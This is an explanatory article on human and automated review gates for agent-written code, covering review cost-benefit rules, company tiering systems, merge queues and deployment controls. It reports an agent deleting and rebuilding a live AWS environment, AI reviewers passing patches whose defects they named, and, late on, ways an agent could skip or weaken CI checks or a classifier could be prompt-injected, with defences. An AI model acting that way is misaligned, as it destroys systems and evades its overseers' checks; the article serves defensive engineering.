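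The tool may be most useful where people pay little attention. In one case Anthropic describes, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken a live service's login checks. The tool flagged it as critical, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

But findings take time to read, and quick feedback can attract more submissions. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers, before and after they started using Copilot's reviewer, with others who had not yet adopted it or never did. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month but later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept increasing.

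Pull requests from humans were merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, while those from bots were merged more slowly. This is weak evidence about coding agents, because only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, such as opening a pull request whenever a software package had a new version. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that an AI reviewer will reduce the total workload just because it speeds up some reviews.

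A team also has to decide whether to read an AI review's comments or only its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model described a specific problem with how the code worked and passed the patch anyway. Haiku, the smallest of the models, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews named the actual defect. The paper suggests that a model may sometimes have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task.

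A person who reads only the verdict would miss these warnings. In the returns example, an AI reviewer might note that the migration gives existing orders a 14-day deadline and still pass it, because the pull request is meant to introduce a 14-day period. The shop's owner, who knows what earlier customers were promised, would recognise the mistake from that remark.

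## Does every change need a person's approval?

Many teams let nothing go live until a person has approved it. The rule is easy to explain to an auditor, and it cost little when colleagues could read most of what a team wrote. Applying it to everything an agent produces, down to a corrected comma on a help page, rests on five premises:

1. People notice faults that automated checks miss.
2. They look carefully enough to find them.
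3. Nothing harmful happens before they approve.
4. The version they approve is the version that goes live.
5. The harm that review prevents exceeds the cost of reviewing.

A premise can hold for one change and fail for another. Requiring a person's approval for every change is justified only if all five premises hold for every change, but to justify reviewing the returns migration, they need to hold only for that migration.

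### What approval can prevent

Now that AI reviewers read code too, it is harder to argue that people notice what automation misses. Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, summarises a paper by Monperrus, who argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost and higher throughput. Vaughan contrasts this with c-CRAB, a benchmark from March 2026 on which AI reviewers covered only about 40% of the tasks. Newer models may well do better. But catching the faulty migration, unlike checking a corrected comma, requires knowing about the shop's promise to earlier customers. A person may remember that promise, but an AI reviewer will know about it only if someone has written it down where the reviewer will look.

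Habituation and heavy workloads make it doubtful that reviewers look carefully. When Vercel, a web hosting company, examined one of its main repositories, it found that people had approved over half of the pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* calls mandatory review "theater" on this basis. That goes too far, since reviewers who left no comment may still have read the changes carefully. A defender of review could also argue that people would read more carefully if they had less to read.

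Vercel's own figures partly support this defence of human review, though it is an argument for reviewing fewer changes. After Vercel stopped requiring approval for low-risk changes, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. Reviews of high-risk changes raised security concerns more often (27.2%, up from 6.3%), but the share of these changes that reviewers waved through barely changed (12.4% before, 11.9% after).

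Approval also comes too late if the agent has already done the damage. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's agent Kiro change a live system without human intervention. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Kiro deleted the system's environment and rebuilt it, and that a tool that shows customers their costs was disrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Employees told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and, The Stack reports, introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". Approval can prevent this kind of damage only if a sandbox or a separate permission keeps the agent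 away from live systems until someone has approved its work.

The approved version can differ from the live one if somebody adds a commit after the approval. Teams can prevent this by cancelling approvals whenever the code changes. Changes elsewhere in the system are harder to deal with. Suppose a reviewer approves the 14-day rule in September while its feature flag is off, and another team then changes how the shop records order dates. When the owner switches the flag on in October, the approved code is the same but may calculate the wrong deadline. A merge queue, which retests changes together before they merge, catches some of these conflicts, but only if a test covers them.

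### A rule for when to review

Even where approval does prevent harm, it may not prevent enough to be worth the trouble. A team can compare the two sides with a simple rule and review a change when

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the change contains a harmful fault after passing the automated checks, and d is the chance that a reviewer would catch that fault. L is the extra loss if the team finds the fault after release instead of before. c is the loss from doing the review, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

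Suppose a fault in the shop's returns code would cost $500 an hour in wrongly refused returns and complaints, and the shop would need 20 hours to notice it and reinstall the old version. L is then $10,000. If p is 5% and d is 40%, a review saves $200 on average (0.05 × 0.4 × $10,000). A review costs $60, so the shop should do one.

Suppose the new code is behind a feature flag, and staff get an alert when refusals rise unusually fast. Someone switches the flag off after an hour, so L falls to $500. The same review now saves only $10 on average, less than the $60 it costs. The chance of a fault would have to exceed 30% for the review to pay for itself, compared with 1.5% when rollback was slow.

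These and the other figures in the table are illustrative:

| Change | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction on a help page | 1% | 80% | $50 | $0.40 | $10 | No |
| Returns code, slow rollback | 5% | 40% | $10,000 | $200 | $60 | Yes |
| Returns code, flag and alert | 5% | 40% | $500 | $10 | $60 | No |
| Migration of existing orders | 5% | 40% | $20,000 | $400 | $60 | Yes |
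| Email to all customers | 2% | 80% | $15,000 | $240 | $20 | Yes |

Fast rollback reduces the loss only if someone notices the fault quickly. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a faulty fix that Microsoft installed on its gateway servers in July 2026. The servers locked up only under a certain kind of load, so the fix stayed in production for over three months, until an outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff treats the case as a failure of software that people wrote and reviewed in the traditional way. The shop's wrong deadlines could stay hidden too. Customers who are told they are too late may give up, so refusals would have to rise sharply before any alert went off.

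Nobody knows p and d exactly, but a rough guess is enough for many changes. If a change could expose every customer's payment details and cost the shop $10 million, a 0.1% chance of a fault makes a review worth $4,000 at the same 40% detection rate. If the true chance is ten times lower, the review is still worth $400. No plausible estimate would justify reviewing the spelling correction, but good estimates matter for changes between these extremes.

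The terms also affect one another. Each additional review lengthens the queue, which raises c, and tires the reviewers, which lowers d for everything else they read. A good AI review beforehand lowers p but may also lower d, because the faults it misses are probably subtle.

The fifth premise therefore fails for some changes. Requiring approval for every change still has one practical advantage, because nobody has to decide which changes are safe. A company that often mistakes dangerous changes for harmless ones may be better off reviewing everything.

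### How Meta sorts its changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of such sorting. Over a year, the number of changes per developer per month at Meta rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of this increase to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves and merges some changes without a person. Meta calls a proposed change a "diff" and merging it "landing".

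An automated change normally goes through these steps:

1. RADAR checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code subject to Sarbanes-Oxley controls and anything that requires additional reviews. It also accepts changes only from automated sources that Meta has vetted.
2. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident and ranks it against other changes. With a threshold of P20, only the safest 20% pass.
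3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It can approve the change only if it puts every part in a safe category, such as formatting or the removal of unused code, and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A single sign of risk, such as a logic error or an exposed password, sends the change to a person.
4. The change must also pass deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules and don't depend on a model's judgement.
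5. RADAR lands the change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The requirements vary with the source of the change:

| Source | What RADAR requires |
|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed mechanical edit, such as reorganising imports | People approve the program once, and its changes skip the AI review |
| A program that uses a language model for its edits | Each change passes the risk score and the AI review |
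| RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine code changes, following a stored prompt called a runbook | The same, plus a good record for that runbook over 60 days and a daily limit |
| A person | An eligible role, membership of a team that handles incidents, and by default a score among the safest 5% |

A runbook's record must show no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. If two runbooks produce identical edits, RADAR will block the one with a history of reverts. Trusted runbooks get a threshold of P50, and other AI sources usually get P20. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so much that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer.

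If RADAR verifies a change that a person wrote, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, no colleague has to review it. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer before landing the change.

RADAR would probably send the shop's returns change to a person. The AI reviewer looks for business rules that need human judgement, and the length of the return period is one. If the shop were a listed company, its Sarbanes-Oxley controls might exclude the change at the first step. But this assumes the checks detect what the change does. An agent could describe the faulty migration as routine data preparation, and the AI reviewer would then have to identify from the code that the migration sets a policy.

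### What Meta's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. On its busiest day it reviewed about 25,000. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

Meta gives RADAR the changes that look safest and sends the rest to people, so RADAR's lower incident rate doesn't mean that it prevents 98% of the incidents human reviewers let through. Suppose edits to help text cause an incident once in 10,000 changes and edits to payment code once in 200, and that review makes no difference to either. If the help text goes through RADAR and the payment code goes to people, RADAR's incident rate will be one fiftieth of the human reviewers' rate, even though it prevented no incidents. The Diff Risk Score was built to predict incidents, so the gap between the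 two rates should be large if the score works.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the changes weren't randomly assigned and that other things changed during the rollout. Meta could measure the effect of human review by taking changes that RADAR would approve and sending a random half of them to people. Incidents among such changes are rare, so the trial would need a very large number of changes, but few companies are better placed to run it.

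Another difficulty is that the paper calculates both rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including some that may never have landed and so could not have caused an incident. If none of the remaining 203,570 changes landed, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high, which would still leave a large gap.

In a footnote, Adams and colleagues say experts examined all the incidents and found none that a human reviewer had detected. A fault that a reviewer catches before release never becomes an incident, so this finding doesn't show that reviewers are useless.

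Meta also relaxed RADAR's threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The approval rate afterwards was about 60%, but the paper doesn't give the rate beforehand. It reports reverts and incidents for all reviewed changes together, so the average could hide a rise after the threshold moved.

The company can still justify skipping review without proving that RADAR is better than a person. By the rule above, review is a poor use of time when p is low enough, even if the reviewer would catch every fault. A low incident rate among unreviewed changes is good evidence that p is low. To judge whether skipping review is justified, we would want to know how many incidents those changes caused and how bad they were, but the paper gives only a ratio.

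### Tiers at Anthropic, Vercel and Ona

Other companies sort changes into simpler risk tiers and give every change in a tier the same level of review. The following three accounts come from the companies themselves, each of which sells AI tools for software development.

The Claude Code team at Anthropic wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, with no increase in reverts or incidents. Wang argues that asking whether a human has read the code is an imprecise way of asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, lists the tiers that the team's classifier assigns:

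| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated and security reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, plus sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can request another human reviewer even when the tier doesn't require one. Every finding from the AI reviewers blocks the merge until someone fixes it or explains why it doesn't need fixing. This can take many rounds when the author is also an agent. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction overnight. About 59% of the places the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so it was finding old problems a few at a time. The team changed its rules for repeat reviews, and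 the share of internal pull requests that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that had to be reverted fell by over 40%. Exactly twice as many merges with a 40% lower revert rate would still mean 20% more reverts in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the tiers caused the improvement. The share could also have fallen because agents wrote more small, safe changes, or because engineers fixed more faults with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

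@IT also reports that the team has no circuit breaker, an automatic rule that would require more approvals when reverts or incidents rise. The engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval. Anthropic is more cautious with its customers. Its Code Review tool leaves approval to people, and in its training material the company tells customers to require a code owner's approval.

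Vercel uses only two risk tiers. A language model reads each pull request's diff, title and description, and must quote evidence from the diff before labeling the risk high or low. Changes to payments, authentication, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high-risk and need human review, as do all pull requests with 100 or more changed files. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and code behind a flag that is switched off. The company's agent approves these, and 58% of the repository's pull requests now merge without human review.

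Vercel introduced the system in stages. The classifier first labelled changes without affecting them, and Vercel adjusted it for about three weeks until it was accurate enough. Engineers then saw the labels and could report mistakes. The agent started approving changes only after that, and Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate rose above three times its usual 1.7%.

None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review had to be reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 (0.39%) that people reviewed anyway. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but its confidence interval for the unreviewed changes includes revert rates up to 0.6%, so they could be somewhat worse than the reviewed ones. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and may have picked those they felt unsure about.

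The one rollback linked to an incident during the experiment involved a high-risk change that a person had approved. In that case the classifier was right and the reviewer was wrong, but the reverse can also happen. The classifier labelled 93% of data-integrity changes high-risk and the other 7% low-risk. Some of that 7% may have been harmless, but a change like the shop's migration could be among them.

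Attackers can also try prompt injection on the classifier. Vercel gives the model no tools, removes invisible characters from its input and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, a person has to review the change. According to Vercel, the worst outcome of a successful attack is one wrongly approved pull request, but that pull request could contain a back door.

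Ona, which makes tools for coding agents, uses fixed criteria. According to Stark's *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (2026), a change is low-risk only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch database migrations, infrastructure, login rules, audit logging or the definitions of data that programs exchange. The returns migration would therefore always go to a person, even if the agent described it as harmless. The size limit is less convincing. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that Anthropic's AI reviewer found problems in 84% of the company's own pull requests with more than 1,000 lines but only 31% of those with fewer than 50, so a 900-line change doesn't seem to belong in the same category as a 10-line change.

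Engineers at Ona can't classify their own changes, and altering the criteria, the agent's prompt or the AI model requires approval from the head of product design and engineering. Any tier system needs a rule like this, because someone who can edit the definition of "low-risk" can avoid review altogether. The AI approves the change, but a person always merges it, and that person may be the author. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but Stark gives no figures for reverts or incidents.

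### The case for stricter approval

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported, in an article reposted by SoylentNews, that Amazon senior vice-president Dave Treadwell had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes. The rule followed outages that included nearly six hours without working checkout on Amazon's shopping site. A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon already had code reviews, so the change was a separate requirement for AI-generated work.

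In its published response, Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. According to another Fortune article (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

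The accounts of the sign-off rule conflict, but Amazon does seem to have tightened some controls. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* repeats a statement by Treadwell, first published by Business Insider, that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail system. These practices reportedly included more documentation and additional approvals. They could apply to changes written by either people or AI, which would fit with Amazon's denial.

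Whatever Amazon did, there are good reasons for a sign-off rule like the one reported. A senior engineer may recognise faults that a junior colleague would miss, which raises d. And when a company starts using agents for a new kind of work, it has no record from which to estimate p. The briefing note cited new uses of AI that still lacked established safeguards as a contributing factor. Meta's system addresses the lack of a record by requiring 60 days of good results from a RACER runbook before RADAR will land its changes. A company can begin with strict approval and relax it as evidence accumulates.

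The reported rule is weak because it sorts changes by whether an engineer used AI. Where agents write 90% of the code, it would send nearly everything to the senior engineers, whose time is the most expensive and who would have the most reason to skim. It would also give a dangerous change only ordinary review if someone wrote it by hand. Amazon's later guidance suggests a move away from this distinction. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) announced that the company had revised its description of the software engineer's job to stress outcomes over tools.

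Stricter review can also mean reviewing earlier. A team at Honeycomb, a company that makes software-monitoring tools, considered ways to relieve its review bottleneck but decided to keep reviewing code before merging and to add reviews of the plan and the prompt for the AI.

A company that uses tiers to let low-risk changes skip review also loses information. When people review everything, they sometimes find a serious fault in a change that looked harmless, and the company learns that its idea of "harmless" is wrong. The company could keep learning this way by having people review a small random sample of low-risk changes, which would also provide the fair comparison missing from Meta's and Vercel's figures.

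How strict review should be depends on the product as well as the change. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that a programmer with a side project for a dozen users needs a different level of review from a team that has to keep a system running. For the same returns code, L is much larger at a shop with a million customers than at one with twenty.

### What people learn from reviewing

The rule leaves out a benefit that review has even when it finds no fault. People who review a colleague's change learn how the system works and what the rest of the team is doing. They can then repair that part of the system when it fails, or notice that their own plans conflict with the change. If the shop's only record of the returns decision is a pull request that nobody read, an employee who answers customers' complaints may not know that older orders keep their 30 days.

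Wang describes building this shared understanding as the second job of code review, after finding faults. According to @IT's summary, nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the program, and the team believes nobody needs one. A member who wants to understand part of it asks Claude, which can explain the current code in a few minutes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that practitioners are testing this claim.

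Few people understand the whole of any large program, with or without agents, and what a reviewer learned in January may be wrong by June. A fresh explanation can be more accurate than a memory. But an engineer who never heard that older orders have a different deadline has no reason to ask about it before changing the returns code. The code may also show that old orders get 30 days but not that the shop promised this to its customers.

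The team has other ways of spreading knowledge. Many members work in open channels where colleagues can follow along. Whoever merges a small or medium change normally fixes it if it breaks, which gives that person a reason to understand the change but doesn't ensure that anyone else does.

Reviewers probably learn less from low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues say the loss of shared knowledge at Meta is acceptable for now because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people typically review. They say this may change as RADAR covers more. At Vercel, 43% of low-risk pull requests still get an optional review. Most of these reviews contain no comments, and Vercel says some teams do them to collaborate and share knowledge.

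If the purpose is learning, reviewing a change doesn't have to delay it. Colleagues can read it after the merge, as they do with some changes at Meta, or the team can go through the week's important changes together. This avoids the delay but still takes people's time, and they may put off the review indefinitely once the change is live.

Someone also has to keep the documentation up to date, because agents rely on it too. In the one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who knew the system might have recognised the advice as wrong.

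## Moving an approved change through the release pipeline

Suppose a colleague has read the returns code and approved its pull request. Merging adds the code to the main branch, deployment installs it on the production servers, and release switches on the new rule for customers. A team can ask a person to decide at each of these points, and each gate stops different problems:

| Gate | What a refusal prevents | What it comes too late for |
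|---|---|---|
| Merge | Other programmers building on faulty code | Anything the code did while the tests ran it |
| Deployment | Crashes in production, and the migration altering real orders | Work that already builds on the merged code |
| Release | Customers losing returns that the shop promised them | Damage from the migration, which ran at deployment |

Some teams have fewer release gates than they think. If every merge starts a deployment and the new rule isn't behind a flag, approving the diff also releases it. Reviewers need to know this because they may be willing to merge unfinished code that they wouldn't release to customers.

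### Which version the approval covers

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub records the diff when a pull request is approved, and a team can have any later change to that diff cancel the approval. Without this setting, an agent could respond to a late comment by rewriting the migration, and the pull request would still count as approved. Attackers could also add dangerous code just before a merge, as the open-source security foundation OpenSSF warns in its recommendation *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*.

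GitHub also has a less strict setting for pull requests with many reviewers. Earlier approvals still count after new commits, but someone other than the person who pushed the latest commit must approve it. This works less well with agents, because the engineer who told an agent what to push may be allowed to approve the agent's commit. GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval on Copilot's pull requests, but a team can't assume the same for its other agents.

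Required checks provide the first evidence, missing from the diff, that the program builds and makes the right decisions about the test orders. But this evidence also applies only to the version tested. If the main branch has changed since the agent started its own branch, the tests ran on a combination of code that will never go live.

GitHub's strict setting for checks requires a branch to include the latest main branch before it merges, while the loose setting doesn't. Under strict checks, each merge puts all other open pull requests out of date. Updating one reruns its tests and can cancel its approval. With dozens of agents' pull requests open, people could spend much of their time reapproving code they have already read.

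### When two good changes fail together

The loose setting avoids this work but can let through a fault that neither diff contains. Suppose the returns change makes the checkout write a deadline into each new order, and the shop refuses any return without a valid deadline. Meanwhile, a second agent builds a form for staff to enter phone orders directly into the database. The agent started from a main branch with no deadline column, so the form doesn't fill one in.

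The two changes edit different files, so Git reports no conflict. The second agent has also written a test that enters a phone order and returns it the next day:

| Version under test | Result |
|---|---|
| Old main branch with the returns change | All existing tests pass, as there are no phone orders yet |
| Old main branch with the phone form | The new test passes, because the old rule needs only the order date |
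| Old main branch with both | The new test fails, because the phone order has no deadline |

A merge queue tests the third version before anything merges. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains that GitHub creates a temporary branch for each pull request in the queue, containing the latest main branch, that pull request and all the pull requests ahead of it. If the returns change is first, GitHub tests it on one branch and both changes on another. When the phone order test fails, GitHub removes the phone form from the queue and merges the returns change alone. The second agent can then add the missing deadline.

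The queue gives the benefit of strict checks with less repeated work because authors don't have to update their branches. But both changes would merge if the second agent's test only confirmed that the form saves an order.

GitHub also has a setting that lets a pull request merge after failing its own checks, as long as the last pull request in its group passes. The setting is meant for tests that fail at random. But if the returns change had a real fault that the next pull request fixed, reverting that second pull request later would bring the fault back.

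Merge queues can also fail. On 23 April 2026, some merges through GitHub's queue undid changes that teams had merged earlier. This happened when a group contained more than one pull request and the queue used squash merges, which combine a pull request's commits into one. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. The fault began at 16:05 UTC. GitHub first announced an investigation at 19:50 (*Incident with Pull Requests*, 2026).

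Careful reviews could not have prevented this, because GitHub changed the code after reviewers approved it. Tests might have missed it too, since undoing an earlier change can also remove the tests that came with it. A more direct check would compare the lines each merge changed with the diff the reviewer approved.

### Building once

After the merge, the CI server builds the package that will run in production. In their book on continuous delivery, Humble and Farley advise building it only once and using the same package everywhere. A second build can differ even if the shop's code hasn't changed, because builds often download other people's libraries. If a new version of a library comes out between the test build and the production build, customers get a combination that nobody has tested.

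A cryptographic hash lets the team confirm that the package is the same. It is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. The shop's record for the returns change might look like this, with the identifiers shortened:

```text
Approved pull request    #812
Merged commit            4be91c0
Package from the build   sha256:9f2c...
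Test environment         sha256:9f2c...
Production               sha256:9f2c...
```

The deployment program should fetch the package by its hash, because a name such as "latest" can later point to a different package.

Matching hashes show that the package in production is the one the team tested, but not that it was built from the code the reviewer approved. An attacker who controls the build server could add a back door before the server calculates the hash. The hash also leaves out settings that differ between environments, such as the database address or feature flags, so the shop could install the right package with a flag switched on by mistake.

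In the test environment, the migration runs on a full table of invented orders, so the team learns how long it takes and whether it would lock customers out of the checkout, which neither the diff nor the automated tests showed. GitHub can require a successful deployment to such an environment before a merge. This keeps more faults out of the main branch, but the package tested comes from the unmerged branch, so the team still has to test the final package.

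### The gate before production

The next approval covers the package and when to deploy it. The colleague who approved the diff on Monday may have good reason to refuse the deployment on Friday, for example because the migration took 40 minutes in testing and the shop expects a busy weekend.

In GitHub, a team can set up an approval gate with a protected environment. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that the team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, and one approval is enough. The team can also limit which branches may deploy or delay a deployment by up to 30 days. GitHub withholds the environment's secrets from the deployment job until a reviewer approves. If the production password is stored only there, an agent that ignores its instructions still can't deploy before approval, because the job doesn't have the password.

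Several default settings weaken this gate. Administrators can bypass it unless the team forbids this. If the team allows deployments only from protected branches but hasn't protected any, every branch can deploy. People can also approve deployments they started unless the team blocks this in the settings. Even then, an engineer may be able to approve a deployment that an agent's account started on their behalf.

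### Partial rollout

A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users first. A team can also do this with a feature flag by switching the new behaviour on for employees, then for 5% of customers, then for everyone. Both methods test the change with real orders and traffic, and with customer behaviour that no tester anticipated.

A small rollout can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the shop takes 2,000 orders a day, and the new code mishandles one order in 1,000. A rollout to 5% of customers covers about 100 orders a day, so the chance of at least one faulty order on the first day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. That chance reaches 95% after 3,000 orders, or 30 days, and someone still has to notice the fault when it happens.

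The rollout of the returns rule must be long enough as well as large enough. If the code makes the return deadline for new orders one day too short, nobody will run into the error until almost two weeks after the release, so a one-day rollout would not reveal it.

Some faults appear only under heavy load. In its report on outages in April 2026, GitHub (2026) describes a new traffic-balancing method that it had rolled out progressively. Under a specific pattern of load, the method made the servers that look up internal addresses fail, which affected 5–7% of GitHub's traffic. A flag was more useful earlier that month, when engineers used one to switch off a faulty cache that was delaying Copilot's coding agent.

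Flags are also code and can have faults. *GitHub Merge Queue Bug* (2026), a post on a personal blog, attributes the April merge queue fault to an incomplete gate, which let experimental code run in production for every squash merge group with more than one pull request. A team should test that the old behaviour continues while the flag is off.

The shop can get better evidence before applying the new rule to any customer. For each return, the program can calculate both the old and the new decision but act only on the old one. The two should always agree for existing orders. If the migration had wrongly given these orders 14 days, the log would show a disagreement when the first customer returned a three-week-old coat, but that customer would still get a refund. If the log stays free of such disagreements, the owner can switch the rule on for everyone, publish the help page and send the email.

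### Releasing a package through npm

The shop can't roll out its public payment plug-in gradually in the same way, because other companies install it on their own servers. Suppose the shop distributes the plug-in through npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages. With ordinary publishing, a new version is available to everyone as soon as a program uploads it.

npm now has a gate at this point. Staged publishing became generally available on 22 May 2026, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced. The shop's CI server builds the package and uploads it to a queue with `npm stage publish`. A maintainer can then download the package and inspect it. If the maintainer approves, npm publishes that same file. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) points out that uploading to the queue doesn't require two-factor authentication (a second proof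 of identity, such as a code from a phone), so automated pipelines keep working. The maintainer has to provide it to approve the package.

This protects against a compromised pipeline as long as the pipeline can't publish directly. npm's trusted publishing feature accepts uploads from particular workflows without a stored password, and a team can limit such a workflow to staging. Since September 2026, a package can have several trusted publishing configurations. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), they never restrict one another, so one forgotten configuration that allows direct publishing lets a workflow skip approval. The same update requires maintainers to wait for npm's malware scan to finish before approving.

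Two-factor authentication shows that a maintainer was present, but not that they inspected the package. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a feature, still rolling out, that lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one authentication. This is convenient for a company that releases many related packages together, but it could encourage maintainers to approve packages without checking them. The page lists each package's hash, which a maintainer could compare with the one the CI server recorded.

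Staging a new package also reveals its name, because npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder under it. The contents stay private until approval.

### When an agent can change its own gate

A pipeline's gates work only if the checks run and the agent can't alter them. The checks don't always run in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system that records an agent's requests for a separate job to carry out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* says that pull requests from these workflows don't trigger CI by default. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains that this default prevents one workflow from starting another in an endless chain.

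Before June 2026, a bot-created pull request on GitHub got stuck waiting for results if the team required certain checks. If the team didn't require them, someone could accidentally merge the change without any tests. Since then, GitHub has prepared the CI runs and let a person with write access start them, according to its *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). GitHub requires the same approval for Copilot's changes. To start the tests automatically, a team can supply a separate access token, which the system uses to push an empty commit to the pull request. This carries the same risk to secrets as automatic runs on Copilot's changes.

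An agent could also weaken the checks, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. GitHub accepts a required check that a workflow has skipped, so an agent that can edit the workflow file could add a condition that skips the returns test, and the pull request would still meet the requirement. An agent with write access to the repository might not need to edit the file, because GitHub lets any person or program with this access set the result of a check. The team can prevent this by naming the one app whose results count.

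By default, Agentic Workflows blocks changes to the `.github` folder, which contains the workflow files, and to the agent's instructions and the lists of libraries that a program uses. A team can instead have these changes open an issue for a person to examine. But a workflow file often just starts a script elsewhere in the repository. If the shop's tests run from `scripts/test.sh`, an agent could delete a line from that script without touching a file on the default list.

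Code-owner rules can cover these files. A file named `CODEOWNERS` lists who is responsible for each part of the repository, and GitHub can require their approval for any change to it. The shop might use these lines:

```text
/.github/      @shop/release-team
/scripts/      @shop/release-team
/tests/        @shop/returns-team
/migrations/   @shop/database-team
```

The file belongs in the `.github` folder, so that the release team also has to approve changes to the list. Requiring approval for every test may be too much, because agents add tests with almost every change. The shop could have people review only changes that delete or alter existing tests.

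These rules don't help if the agent works with an administrator's credentials, since administrators can bypass branch protection by default. The agent should have its own account, which can push to its own branches but can't merge, change the rules or deploy. A separate account should handle deployment, with its password stored in the protected environment. The agent may then weaken a test, but it can't put the result into production without a person's approval.

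### Are changes getting stuck before the merge?

With so many gates, agents might produce changes faster than teams can merge them. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) claims that this is happening at most companies. CircleCI, which sells a CI/CD service, analysed more than 28 million workflow runs from September 2025. A workflow run is one automated series of steps, such as building and testing a change. Compared with a year earlier, the number of daily runs changed as follows:

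| Teams | Feature branches | Main branch | All branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +15.2% | −6.8% | +4.3% |
| 90th percentile | +49.3% | +1.0% | +47.2% |
| 95th percentile | +85.1% | +26.2% | +96.8% |

People and agents work on changes in feature branches before merging them. CircleCI's headline figure, a 59% rise, averages all branches and all teams, so it doesn't describe feature branches or a typical team. A few very large users probably raise the average. The busiest ran about 136,000 workflows a day, around 13% of all runs in the sample.

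The median team's figures fit CircleCI's explanation that AI helps people write more code, which then gets stuck in review and testing. But the company counted pipeline runs rather than changes, and Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery* that a run is neither a deployment nor a finished feature. An agent that needs five attempts to pass the tests adds five runs to a feature branch and perhaps one to the main branch. A team that adopts a merge queue may also move runs from the main branch to temporary branches, even if it merges as much as before.

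CircleCI reports that only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. The company blames AI-written code, but that is also an inference, because its stated method doesn't measure which teams used AI or which code AI wrote. Unreliable tests or more demanding checks could have contributed.

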